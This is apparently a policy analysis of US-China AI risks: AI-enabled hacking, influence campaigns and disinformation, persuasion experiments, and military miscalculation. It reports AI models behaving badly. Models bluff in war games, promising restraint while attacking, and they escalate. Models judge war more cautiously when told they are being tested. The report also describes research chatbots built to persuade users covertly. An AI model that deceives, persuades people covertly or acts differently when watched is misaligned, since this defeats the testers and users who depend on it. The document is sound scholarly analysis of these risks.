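Anthropic can observe little beyond how people use Claude. If an attacker runs Kimi on a private computer, neither Anthropic nor Moonshot will have a record of it. Company reports will therefore tend to miss attacks that use open-weight models, and no company can stop those attacks. Anthropic also says it chose its 2026 cases because they were notable and new, so they cannot show what typical misuse looks like or how often it succeeds.

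Anthropic has commercial and political interests in the subject. It sells AI to defenders, competes with the Chinese companies it accuses of distillation, and wants tighter controls on chips. Calling a model dangerous can also advertise how capable it is. But some of these disclosures were embarrassing, since they revealed that spies had fooled Claude and that Anthropic's own tests had led to attacks on strangers' computers.

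Outsiders can check more of the 2026 report than of the 2025 report. The 2025 report named no victims and included none of the technical traces that would let other security teams look for the same intruders. The 2026 report lists such traces for several groups, and Microsoft had independently described one of the Russian group's methods in July. But readers still depend heavily on Anthropic's judgement about who the attackers were in the Chinese cases.

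Epoch AI, a research group that collected the public evidence on Mythos, reports a sceptical argument that another model, GPT-5.5, matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking tests and that its release led to no catastrophe. This is a fair reason not to infer disaster from test scores. Later results from AISI, a British institute that does not sell models, leave little doubt that the abilities are real, but how much harm follows from them depends on defenders as much as on models.

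Government claims deserve the same scrutiny. The American claim about the French supermarkets and the Chinese claims about the NSA come from officials who publish much less than they know and have an obvious interest in how the public sees the other country.

### Evidence that would settle the question

Figures from China would help most in answering this question. If Chinese hospitals, factories and banks suffer AI-assisted extortion at rates similar to those in the West, then this crime threatens both countries and Chinese officials have a strong practical reason to help. If attackers mostly leave China alone, cooperation on crime would mainly benefit the United States, and American negotiators should expect to offer something in return. The two governments would have to count incidents the same way and agree on a test for when AI made a real difference. They could exchange totals without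 naming victims.

Better tests would also narrow the disagreement about how serious the threat is. AISI has run its ranges without human defenders, so it cannot yet say how often a model would beat a competent security team that was also using AI. Repeating the tests with such a team would show whether the large gains in 2026 allow models to break into well-run organisations or mostly speed up attacks on poorly defended ones. In the second case, routine security fixes at home would help more than diplomacy. Chinese laboratories could run the same ranges, which would make it harder for either side to dismiss the results as propaganda.

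For individual attacks, the missing evidence is a record of which model the attackers used and what it did. Companies that run closed models have such records and could let independent investigators examine them. Records for open-weight models may exist only on the attacker's machine, which police would have to seize. Until investigators can examine these records more often, claims like Bessent's will usually be impossible to confirm or refute.

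## Do the two governments mean the same thing by misinformation?

American and Chinese officials both warn about false content made with AI, but they fear different things. American officials have worried mainly about foreign governments secretly trying to sway Americans, while Chinese officials worry about any message that could weaken the Communist Party's hold on power, even if it is true. AI has made such messages much cheaper to produce, and chatbots have changed people's minds in large experiments. However, most of the covert campaigns that investigators have exposed seem to have reached few people.

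### What each government wants to stop

The First Amendment protects most false political statements, so American officials generally cannot order a website to delete a lie. They have focused on who is behind a message and whether that person is hiding their involvement. If Chinese officials run fake American accounts, the US government considers this a covert influence operation even when the posts are accurate. An American who believes the same posts can legally repeat them.

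The US government now does less to counter foreign influence operations than it did under Biden. In February 2025 Attorney General Pam Bondi disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force. Two months later Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the State Department office that tracked foreign propaganda, which he accused of censoring Americans. In August Tulsi Gabbard, then director of national intelligence, announced cuts to the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which had combined several agencies' intelligence on foreign influence.

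The Trump administration also distrusts the word "misinformation". On his first day back in office, Trump signed an order accusing the previous government of using it as a pretext to suppress lawful speech. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration told NIST, the federal standards institute, to remove references to misinformation from its guidance on AI risk. But the same plan called for testing whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points. In September, NIST reported that DeepSeek's models echoed four times as many misleading party narratives as the American models it tested. The administration therefore still worries about foreign influence, but more as a fault of Chinese products than as a general problem of false content.

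American federal rules on AI content address specific harms. In 2024, after a forged recording of Biden urged people in New Hampshire not to vote, the Federal Communications Commission confirmed that its limits on automated calls also covered AI voices. The Take It Down Act of 2025 requires platforms to remove intimate images published without the subject's consent, including AI forgeries.

Chinese officials use broader terms than "misinformation". In 2011 China, Russia, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan proposed a United Nations code of conduct for "information security". Signatories would have promised to curb information that undermined other countries' political, economic or social stability, even if it was true. The term "cognitive warfare" is just as broad. A Chinese text translated in Sinification's *America's Cognitive Warfare Against China* defines it as systematic infiltration of other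 countries' "thoughts, cultures, and values" for political ends. An accurate foreign news report could fit that definition if a Chinese official thought its publisher had a political motive. American military writers also use the term, but it has no commonly accepted definition, according to *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, an article from the US Marine Corps University.

In his September 2026 essay, the intelligence chief Chen Yixin accused hostile forces of using AI to spread political rumours. He put this danger first among six AI risks, according to Martin's *China spy chief points at US AI models in cyber threat warning* (2026). China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that he also warned of "harmful information" and called the spread of both rumours and harmful information a direct threat to China's "political, institutional and ideological security".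 He listed harmful information separately from rumours, so it presumably need not be false.

The Chinese market for monitoring software shows how true information can count as a threat. *Outsourcing Influence* (Ohlberg, 2026), a study for the German Marshall Fund, describes a large industry that helps officials detect and contain "public opinion incidents". GoLaxy, a Beijing company in this industry, once advertised its system using the 2008 Sanlu milk scandal as an example. The public anger was justified, because the milk powder was contaminated and had made many infants ill, but for an official who bought the software, the anger was still something to manage.

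China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, are less political. Companies whose services generate text, images, sound or video must add a label that people can see or hear, and hide another in the file's data. Platforms must look for the hidden label and tell users when they find it or suspect that AI made the content. The rules also forbid removing or forging labels.

Readers can learn from a label how a picture was made, but not whether its message is true. Labels would expose many careless forgeries, but an operative running an open-weight model on a private computer could leave them out. China controls the message through other rules. AI companies must pass a government security review before offering a chatbot to the public, and regulations from 2023 require the chatbot's answers to uphold "core socialist values".

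| Example | American approach | Chinese approach |
|---|---|---|
| A criminal imitates a relative's voice to ask for money | Crime | Crime |
| A foreign agency posts true stories through fake accounts | Covert influence operation | Cognitive warfare |
| A citizen repeats a false political rumour in good faith | Usually protected speech | Police may punish the citizen |
| A citizen describes a real official scandal | Protected speech | Censors may remove it as harmful |

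### How AI changes an influence operation

To influence people in another country, an organisation must produce messages, choose whom to target, reach those people and change what they think or do. AI has made writing and targeting messages much cheaper, but it has helped less with reaching people.

Chinese propaganda offices have always had enough people to post comments at home. Ohlberg mentions a network of 20 million part-time volunteers organised through the Communist Youth League. For campaigns abroad, the offices have been short of staff who write foreign languages well. A language model can write in dozens of languages and give each fake account its own personality, so a small team can now produce material that once required many fluent writers.

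Targeting used to take a lot of work because someone had to study each person and write a suitable message. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that language models may remove that limit. But tailored messages may not persuade much better. In *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) ran experiments in the United States and found no clear advantage over a generic message. Detailed profiles may be more useful for choosing whom to harass, blackmail or recruit.

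To spread the messages, an operation needs accounts that platforms do not delete and real people who pay attention to them. AI can do some of the clerical work. Accounts of Chinese origin asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). But platforms look for accounts that behave alike, and evading detection takes more work. GoLaxy's internal documents describe fake users who each post from a single device, at a stable internet address and in a fixed time zone. These precautions make each account more believable but make a large network harder to run.

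Some operations do not need to persuade anyone. Ohlberg describes Chinese networks that flood a discussion at a sensitive moment so that readers cannot find news of a protest, or that report a critic's posts in large numbers until the platform removes them. AI helps with this kind of disruption.

### What the persuasion experiments found

In the largest study, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues had 76,977 British adults discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models, which were instructed to change the participants' minds (*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, *Science*, December 2025). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. The researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation.

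The most persuasive standard model, a March 2025 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, moved opinions by almost 12 points. Conversations were 41 to 52 percent more persuasive than a 200-word message written by the same model. When the researchers contacted some participants a month later, 36 to 42 percent of the effect remained.

The models persuaded people mostly with facts, or claims that looked like facts. A model was most persuasive when the researchers told it to fill the conversation with information, and each additional claim was associated with a further shift of about 0.3 points. The methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Giving a model information about the participant added only 0.43 points on average, which again suggests that personal profiles contribute little to persuasion. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) reports that, with every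 technique combined, the researchers estimated a shift of 16 points overall and 26 among people who were initially opposed.

A propagandist would not need the best model. The researchers had a small open-weight model write at least 12 replies at each turn and used a second model to pick the most persuasive. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to 9, roughly matching that of an earlier version of GPT-4o. A government or gang could do the same, and no American company could cut it off.

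A companion study by Lin and colleagues in *Nature* concerned real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked with a chatbot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. A co-author told Polskie Radio that the pro-Harris chatbot moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and the pro-Trump chatbot moved likely Harris voters 2.3 points towards Trump. The effects were larger among about 1,500 Canadians and 2,100 Poles, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Are Shockingly Good at Political Persuasion*. They were largest among 500 people in Massachusetts who discussed a ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs, which most people probably know less about than they do about Trump.

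Vargiu and Nai write that political advertising usually changes fewer than one vote in a hundred, so these are large effects for a short conversation. But they are shifts in support, and someone who moves from 20 to 24 on a scale of support for Harris will probably still vote for Trump. The participants also knew that the chatbot would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia's *Chatbots may influence voting intentions* (2025), and a covert foreign campaign would not give that warning.

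More recently, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured what people did after the conversation. In two experiments with 14,779 British adults, reported in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, they asked some participants to sign real petitions. In the second experiment, a conversation with an AI model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures, and the effect on signing was concentrated among people who already supported the cause.

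A foreign operation might therefore achieve more by getting angry people to act than by converting their opponents. But signing a petition is quick and free, so the result is weak evidence about whether a chatbot could get people to join a riot.

### Campaigns outside the laboratory

The most detailed public evidence about a Chinese company comes from nearly 400 pages of leaked GoLaxy documents. A research institute affiliated with the state-run Chinese Academy of Sciences founded GoLaxy in 2010. According to Vanderbilt University's *AI propaganda has arrived; Vanderbilt experts call for action* (2025), the researchers who published the documents concluded that GoLaxy had apparently run AI-driven campaigns in Hong Kong and Taiwan. The Record reported that they also found files on about 2,000 American public figures, including at least 117 Republican members of Congress.

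Brett Benson, one of the researchers, said that cost, scale and human labour had once limited propaganda and that "those limits no longer apply". Ohlberg is more restrained about the same company, GoLaxy. The accounts identified in the files were at an early stage and did not yet seem to be running sophisticated campaigns. The company struggled to create fake users on Facebook and was short of money. Most Chinese systems of this kind still depended on human operators.

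Ohlberg's view fits the evidence better, because a company's plans and sales material tend to describe what it hopes to do. The files are good evidence that GoLaxy collected data on Americans, but Schneier's *Details About Chinese Surveillance and Propaganda Companies* quotes the Vanderbilt researchers themselves as saying they found no active operations outside the Indo-Pacific. The documents also indicate that GoLaxy worked with senior intelligence, party and military bodies, but nobody has publicly confirmed direct government control, Defense One (2025) reported. The company says it has no government affiliation, according to The Wire China's *GoLaxy in the News* (2025).

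GoLaxy's work on Taiwan went further. The Taiwanese research group Doublethink Lab found 170 detailed files on politicians and about 23 million household registration records, according to The Online Citizen's *Leaked documents expose China's AI-powered surveillance and influence network targeting Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan has about 23 million people, so the records may cover nearly everyone. Taipei Times (2026) reported that the purpose was to follow public opinion during elections and design campaigns to divide Taiwanese society.

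Chinese accounts in Taiwan mostly try to make people distrust their own government, and spend less effort praising China, according to FPRI's *Inside China's Cognitive Warfare Playbook Against Taiwan* (2026). Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 2.16 million pieces of disputed information in 2024, up from 1.33 million the year before. Those figures measure how much the bureau found, not how many people read or believed it. The Democratic Progressive Party, the main target, won the presidency again in January 2024, although nobody can know what its share of the vote would have been without the campaigns.

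American technology companies provide most of the other evidence. In February 2026 OpenAI disclosed that it had banned an account linked to Chinese law enforcement whose user had tried to discredit Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, according to Axios' *Chinese law enforcement tried using ChatGPT to discredit Japan's PM, OpenAI says* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) reports that ChatGPT refused to help plan the campaign. The user also asked it to edit status reports on wider operations, one of which mentioned 300 operators in a single province and the use of Chinese models on local computers. Such an organisation still needs many people, but an American company's refusal does little to stop it.

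OpenAI reported in June that it had banned two more groups of accounts that probably originated in China and had tried to influence American debates about AI (*PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US*, 2026). Some of the accounts invented American and Chinese immigrant characters to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. One likely fake account posted an AI-edited picture of a data centre on X. OpenAI also found links between one group and an earlier Chinese operation, but said they were not enough to prove a connection (*Disrupting malicious uses of AI*).

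Audience figures are scarce, and those available are mostly low. Google removed more than 7,700 YouTube channels linked to China in the second quarter of 2025. In 2022, before capable chatbots were widespread, it examined the same long-running Chinese network and found that most of the channels had no subscribers and over 80 percent of the videos had fewer than 100 views. Ben Nimmo, OpenAI's lead investigator, said in June 2025 that AI had generally not brought more engagement to the operations the company had recently disrupted.

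OpenAI has since argued that likes and retweets are the wrong measure. Its *AI and the Future of Democratic Defense* describes Chinese "cyber special operations" that combine online manipulation with offline pressure on critics. The objection is fair when the aim is to frighten a dissident, because an operation can succeed even if only that person sees it. It does not show that campaigns to change public opinion in Japan or the United States are more effective than their likes and retweets suggest.

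Chinese complaints about American operations also have some basis. Reuters reported in 2024 that Trump had authorised the CIA in 2019 to use false online identities to spread damaging stories about Xi's government. American officials told Reuters that the stories were based on fact. Reuters also found that the American military had used at least 300 fake accounts to discredit China's COVID vaccine in the Philippines. Neither operation depended on AI chatbots, but both give Chinese officials a reason to doubt that the US government objects to covert influence in principle. The word "misinformation" is also a poor basis for an agreement, because the CIA could deny spreading any by saying that its stories were based on fact.

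### Strong experiments and weak campaigns

The experiments measure a persuasive chatbot's effect on people who are already talking with it. A real campaign first has to get people to talk with it. If a conversation moves people by 10 points but only one person in a thousand has one, average opinion moves by a hundredth of a point.

A field experiment published in November 2026 tested this difference directly. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) recruited 3,160 registered voters in three American states to use a general-purpose chatbot they had built. After four ordinary weeks, some participants received a version with secret instructions to argue against their view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. They used this version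 for eight weeks. Other participants used an unmodified chatbot, and some of those had one openly persuasive conversation on the subject at the end.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion had about a tenth of the effect of a single open conversation (0.034 versus 0.36 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary). When the researchers treated the results as a hypothetical vote on a payment of $1,500 a month, the open conversation shifted the vote by 21 percentage points and the covert persuasion shifted it by one.

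Lack of opportunity was one cause. The researchers paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, chose a subject that touches on jobs and money, and added features that encouraged talk about the economy. Even so, the chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of the people it was meant to persuade never encountered the subject.

The covert messages were also weaker than an open argument. Even among people whom the chatbot did try to persuade, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. A covert message contained about 54 words on the subject, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Participants also rated the covertly persuasive chatbot as more biased than the ordinary one and were less willing to keep using it.

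The study is the best available explanation of why the laboratory results have not yet appeared in public life, but it tested the case of a company secretly changing its own chatbot. Most exposed Chinese operations use fake accounts on other companies' platforms, where they have even less control over what people see. A Chinese chatbot that was popular abroad would be closer to what the study tested. The researchers also told their chatbot to be discreet, and a government willing to risk exposure could be more forceful.

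Evidence from real campaigns has its own bias, because investigators can report only the operations they catch. A skilled campaign might have reached many people without anyone tracing it to China. It seems less likely that one has changed millions of minds unnoticed, since millions of people would have had to see its messages. Small effects could still decide a close election, and campaigns will have more opportunity to influence voters if more people ask chatbots for political advice. In late September 2026, conversations about elections or voting made up about 0.51 percent of American conversations with Claude, according to Anthropic figures that Velez and colleagues cite.

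### Fraud, forged statements and panic

The two governments' most obvious common interest is in stopping fraud, because criminals want money whatever the victim's politics. In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the British engineering company Arup transferred about $25 million after a video call in which AI forgeries imitated senior colleagues. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) covers romance scams as well as covert political operations. Chinese and American police already cooperate against online fraud, and could extend that work to AI forgeries without agreeing on what counts as harmful speech.

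The two governments also share an interest in preventing people from forging their leaders' words, because both need foreign officials to know when a message is genuine. In mid-2025 someone used AI to imitate Secretary of State Marco Rubio's voice and writing, and contacted three foreign ministers, an American governor and a member of Congress. The two governments could agree on how to confirm or deny a suspicious statement quickly, which would matter most if a forgery appeared during a military crisis. Neither would have to give up any covert operations except forging statements by the other's leaders.

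Misinformation that causes panic is harder for the two governments to agree on, although both countries have experienced false alarms. In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon spread online and American share prices briefly fell. That spring, police in Gansu province detained a man they accused of using ChatGPT to write a false story about a fatal train crash. The story drew more than 15,000 clicks.

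But a government that wants to prevent panic may also suppress a true warning. In January 2020, police in Wuhan reprimanded a doctor, Li Wenliang, for making what they called false comments after he warned colleagues about the illness later named COVID-19. An American official could not safely promise to help stop "rumours" in a crisis if the Chinese government decided which reports were rumours. A promise limited to forged official statements would avoid most of this problem, because the supposed speaker can say whether a statement is genuine.

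### Why hacking gets more attention in the talks

Chen put political security ahead of hacking, but the two governments' public statements about shared AI dangers have given hacking far more prominence. One reason is that the most dangerous hackers may be criminals whom neither government controls, while the two governments are themselves the main suspects in large influence operations.

The United States has little to gain from raising misinformation. The current administration accuses its predecessor of censoring Americans in the name of fighting misinformation, so it would find it awkward to sign a joint text against misinformation with a government that censors openly. It has also closed or cut the offices whose staff would have prepared such talks. China can already control most of what its citizens read through domestic law, so it needs American help less against misinformation than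 against hackers or runaway AI agents.

Hacking has also produced clearer warnings than misinformation has. Claude Mythos found flaws in widely used software, and AI agents have broken into companies. There is no comparable evidence that an AI influence operation has changed the outcome of an election or caused a major crisis. If one did, misinformation would probably move up the agenda, but the two governments would still have to decide whether they were discussing forged content, secret foreign sponsorship or speech that one of them disliked.

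## Does AI make military miscalculation more likely?

A forged order or an unexplained break-in is most dangerous when two armed forces already expect a fight. AI could then make miscalculation more likely because it speeds up decisions, sometimes gives confident but wrong advice, and adds to the odd events each side must interpret. No AI system is publicly known to have brought the United States and China close to war, so the evidence comes from accidents with older automated systems, experiments on people, and games in which AI models play national leaders. Commanders could also use AI to catch mistakes, so its effect depends heavily on how armed forces use it.

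### How machines can contribute to a misreading

Time is one of the best protections against misreading an adversary. During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, President John F. Kennedy's advisers held 43 hours of recorded meetings, according to Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026). Several advisers favoured air strikes at first, and Kennedy had time to choose a naval blockade instead. If AI lets one side find targets and plan strikes in minutes, the other may fear losing its forces unless it moves just as fast. Its commanders might then approve whatever their software suggests. This could happen even if neither side wants a war, as long as each believes waiting is the greater risk.

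That pressure is weaker on a country whose nuclear forces could survive a first strike, because it can wait for better information and still retaliate. China has more reason to worry than the United States. It has just over 600 warheads, while the United States has more than 5,000, according to Associated Press' *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026). AI may also help American forces track China's submarines and mobile launchers.

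Automation bias is the habit of accepting a machine's answer even when other evidence contradicts it. In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet returning from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The battery's software had classified the jet as an enemy missile, and the soldiers accepted the classification. The Patriot followed rules that engineers had written, whereas a modern AI system learns its rules from data, which makes its mistakes harder to predict.

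Warning systems can also fail on their own. In September 1983, a Soviet satellite system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that the report was false. The system had registered sunlight on clouds as launches. An AI system might make fewer such errors, but its developers would have almost no examples of a nuclear power preparing to attack another. They would have to train it on exercises, smaller wars and simulations, which might not resemble a real crisis.

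If a drone strays across a boundary because of a software fault or a lost connection, the other side may assume that somebody ordered it to. But the absence of a crew can also help calm a crisis. When Iran shot down an American surveillance drone in June 2019, Trump called off a retaliatory strike and said that killing an estimated 150 people would be out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft.

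A cyber intrusion is hard to interpret because a spy and a saboteur need much the same access. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible air strikes on Iraq, intruders broke into Defense Department computers. Officials suspected Iraq, but investigators traced the break-ins to two teenagers in California and a young Israeli who had coached them. AI agents could make confusing break-ins like these more common.

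Forged orders have so far been crude. In March 2022 a fake video showed President Volodymyr Zelensky telling Ukrainian soldiers to lay down their arms, and he quickly denied it. Today's tools could produce a more convincing video, and hackers inside a military network could deliver it through a channel that soldiers trust. A forgery can do damage even if nobody obeys it, because officers lose time checking it and may then doubt a genuine order to hold fire.

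### Why most alarms from an accurate system can be false

Suppose a rival prepares to attack on one day in 1,000, and an AI system watches for signs of these preparations. It flags 99 percent of the days on which they are under way and wrongly flags 1 percent of other days. Over 100,000 days, these illustrative numbers give the following results.

| | Preparations under way | Quiet | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
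| Alarm | 99 | 999 | 1,098 |
| No alarm | 1 | 98,901 | 98,902 |
| Total | 100 | 99,900 | 100,000 |

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms are correct, so a given alarm is right about 9 percent of the time. Most people would expect a much higher figure from a system that seems to be 99 percent accurate. The reason is that quiet days are so common that 1 percent of them far outnumber all the days of real danger. The same calculation in one line is:

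(0.99 × 0.001) ÷ (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.999) ≈ 0.09

The alarm still raises the chance that preparations are under way from 0.1 percent to 9 percent. That is a good reason to look more closely, but the chance is far too low to justify an attack. Even a correct alarm detects only preparations, and a government may prepare for a war in order to deter one.

How often the alarm is right depends on the political situation. If preparations were under way on one day in ten, as they might be during a severe crisis, the same alarm would be right about 92 percent of the time. Officials therefore need to judge how likely an attack was before the alarm, which the sensors cannot measure. Petrov reasoned roughly this way in 1983, when he thought a real American attack was unlikely to begin with five missiles. An officer who already believed war was coming might have drawn the opposite conclusion from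 the same warning.

Better engineering makes alarms more reliable. If the system wrongly flagged only 0.1 percent of quiet days, about half its alarms would be correct. Adding a second system of the original quality would help more. If both raised the alarm and their errors were unrelated, the chance of real preparations would rise from 9 percent to about 91 percent. But two AI systems that learned from the same past exercises, or that receive pictures from the same satellite, will tend to make the same mistakes, so a second alarm would raise confidence while adding little evidence.

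People can also learn to ignore a system after repeated false alarms. In this example, a false alarm would come about once every 100 days and a correct one less than once every 1,000 days. After ten false alarms, a tired crew might dismiss the eleventh alarm even if it were real.

### How the dangers could combine in the Taiwan Strait

In a hypothetical crisis, the Chinese armed forces begin a large exercise around Taiwan. American software compares the ships, fuel deliveries and radio traffic with those of earlier exercises and reports that this one looks like preparation for an invasion. The American commander moves aircraft from Okinawa and Guam to smaller airfields, so that one missile attack cannot destroy them all. Chinese software monitoring the same airfields flags the move as preparation for a strike.

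That night a Chinese naval drone loses its connection and hits an American destroyer. Engineers on Guam, where the Volt Typhoon hackers have already targeted organisations, find an AI agent in the port's power network. It may have been there for months, and its operators may have wanted only information. Then a recording spreads online in which a Chinese general appears to order ships to open fire.

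American officials now have four warnings, and each makes the others look more believable, but the warnings are not independent. The drone was there because of the exercise. The engineers found the agent because the crisis made them search harder, and whoever forged the recording chose that night because people would believe it. Chinese officials have the same difficulty interpreting the American aircraft, which the United States moved as a precaution against China. Each side treats the other's precautions as evidence of a threat, so a misreading can grow without anyone lying.

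If both commanders believe that whoever fires first will keep more ships and missiles, neither has much reason to wait for an explanation. A call between them might clear up confusion about the drone and the recording. ABC News reported that the two governments agreed in September 2026 to speed up work on military crisis communications.

There are also good reasons to expect such a crisis to stop short of war. An invasion of Taiwan would take weeks of preparation that satellites could see, so officials would not have to rely on the events of one night. The two governments have also settled a deadly accident through diplomacy before. In April 2001 a Chinese fighter collided with an American surveillance plane near Hainan, killing the Chinese pilot, and China held the 24 American crew members for 11 days before releasing them. Taiwan would be a harder case, because the leaders have less room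 to back down over it. At their November meeting, Xi urged the American side to avoid "major disruptions" to the relationship over Taiwan, according to Xinhua.

### Who trusts the machine too much

The largest experiment on over-trust in a military setting is Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, sometimes with advice from an AI system or a human analyst, to learn when people would change their answers to match the advice.

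More experience with AI did not steadily improve people's judgement. Those with the least experience were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little knowledge tended to trust it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and people's confidence in their own judgement also affected the results.

If soldiers behave the same way, a short course on a new decision-support system could do harm, because it might take them from suspicion to over-trust without teaching them enough to notice errors. But the participants were members of the public, and nobody would die if they chose wrongly. An air-defence crew has more practice, far more at stake, less time, and a commanding officer waiting for an answer. Some of these differences should reduce over-trust and others should increase it, so the size of the effect in a real unit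 is unknown.

### What happened when language models played war games

Over-trust in AI is more dangerous if the AI tends to recommend force. Researchers have tested language models for this tendency by having them play leaders in simulated crises. An influential early study, *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, by Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), put eight fictional countries in a game that lasted 14 simulated days. In each run, a single model played all eight countries and could choose from 27 actions, ranging from peaceful negotiation to a nuclear strike.

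The researchers tested five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, in a game that began with no conflict, an invasion or a cyberattack. All five escalated, even when there was no conflict at the start, and in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to build up arms against each other and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The most erratic was a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training to make it helpful and safe. These models are long out of date, so the study is useful mainly as the start of a line of research.

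In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) had 214 national security experts play a fictional US-China crisis in teams, then had language models simulate the same teams. The models and the experts agreed to a considerable extent on the broad response, but they differed on individual actions, and the models could be more aggressive. Payne puts this more strongly, writing that the models were significantly more aggressive than the humans.

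The simulated players were also far too agreeable to be realistic when the models had to invent the discussion within a team. Describing the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths did not significantly change what the team did. A planner who used a model to predict how Chinese leaders would argue among themselves could therefore get a plausible answer that missed the most important disagreements.

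Payne, of King's College London, used newer models and a longer game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed superpowers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal and action could differ, so a model could promise restraint but attack. Both sides moved at the same time.

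The models bluffed without being told to. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. All-out nuclear attacks were rare but occurred. No model ever gave way or withdrew, although models sometimes reduced the level of violence. Conflict escalated faster when each side found the other's threats highly credible, whereas governments hope credible threats will prevent escalation.

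Deadlines greatly changed the models' behaviour. Claude won all its games without a deadline but only a third of those with one, while GPT-5.2 won none without a deadline and three-quarters with one. Payne describes one model that seemed passive in open-ended games but was willing to use strategic nuclear weapons when it faced defeat at a deadline. Each of these rates comes from only four to eight games, so the exact percentages are unreliable. The reversal still suggests that a military could test a model in calm conditions and learn little about the advice it would give in the last hour of a crisis.

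Payne also built accidents into the game. The software occasionally replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one to simulate a technical failure or an unauthorised attack. It disclosed the accident only to that model and presented it to the rival as an ordinary attack. Similarly, a government whose drone malfunctioned near Taiwan would know it was an accident but have no easy way to prove it.

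### A model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested

An army that wanted a cautious system would presumably test it before buying it. In *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, Chupilkin (2026) found a serious weakness in such tests. He asked 20 models from 13 developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Moonshot, to play a leader deciding whether to start a full-scale war and to rate their willingness from 0 to 100.

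The scenarios varied five forecasts (the probability of success, domestic support, civilian victims, military victims and economic cost), each either low or high, which gave 32 combinations. Every model rated each combination ten times in the ordinary version and ten times with an extra opening sentence saying that the model was being tested for alignment with human values. This produced 12,800 judgements.

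The extra sentence reduced the models' average willingness to start a war from 20.72 to 7.29. Scores fell for all 20 models, by about 5 to almost 27 points. In the ordinary version, the probability of success had the largest effect on the answers of 17 models, but once the sentence was added, civilian victims had the largest effect for 12.

Once Chupilkin adjusted for the lower scores, the weight the models gave to civilian victims had hardly changed on average. The main change was that they gave less weight to the chance of winning and to support at home. He says the result does not prove that any model was deceiving its testers. Even without deception, a system could appear cautious when a military buyer inspects it and give more weight to victory once it is in use.

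The sentence was unusually direct, and an army could leave it out. But a model that has read thousands of similar exercises might still recognize that a scenario is artificial. Chupilkin recommends that testers compare obvious and less obvious versions of the same test, and report both the average score and which facts changed the answers.

### What the games cannot show about real command

In these games, a language model decides for a whole country, which neither government says it intends to allow. A model would more likely summarise reports or suggest options to an officer, who would discuss them with other officers and might need a lawyer's advice or a minister's approval. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) argues that AI's military consequences depend more on organisations than on what any one model can do. A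 game that includes only models leaves those organisations out.

The design of a game also affects how violent it becomes. Every contest in Payne's tournament produced a winner, and 86 percent ended in a knockout. Real crises usually end with neither, often because both leaders find a way to claim success. In Chupilkin's experiment, where the only question was whether the model would start a war, the average answer was firmly against it even without the extra sentence. Models may tend to decide against starting a war but still be quick to escalate a crisis written for them.

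Models also have nothing at stake in a war game. Kennedy and his Soviet counterpart, Nikita Khrushchev, were afraid in 1962, and the fear made them careful. Human players in a war game don't face death either, so the 214 experts' choices are only a rough guide to how officials would behave in a real crisis.

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (2026) uses a dispute over Greenland to test eight models and compares their actions with a database of how governments behaved in territorial disputes involving superpowers from 1945 to 2015. Such comparisons can show whether models escalate more than governments did, but not how a tired officer will respond to a model's advice.

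The most useful experiment would give trained staff officers a decision-support system with hidden errors and measure how many they caught, with and without time pressure. Armed forces could run these tests during ordinary exercises, and some may already do so, but they have little reason to publish the results. Until they do, the war games are best read as evidence that model advice can be aggressive and unstable, not of how likely a war is.

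### How AI could make mistakes less likely

Human judgement also fails when no AI is involved. In July 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the plane was climbing, but crew members, who believed they were under attack, reported that it was descending towards them. A system that alerted the crew to the contradiction might have saved the airliner.

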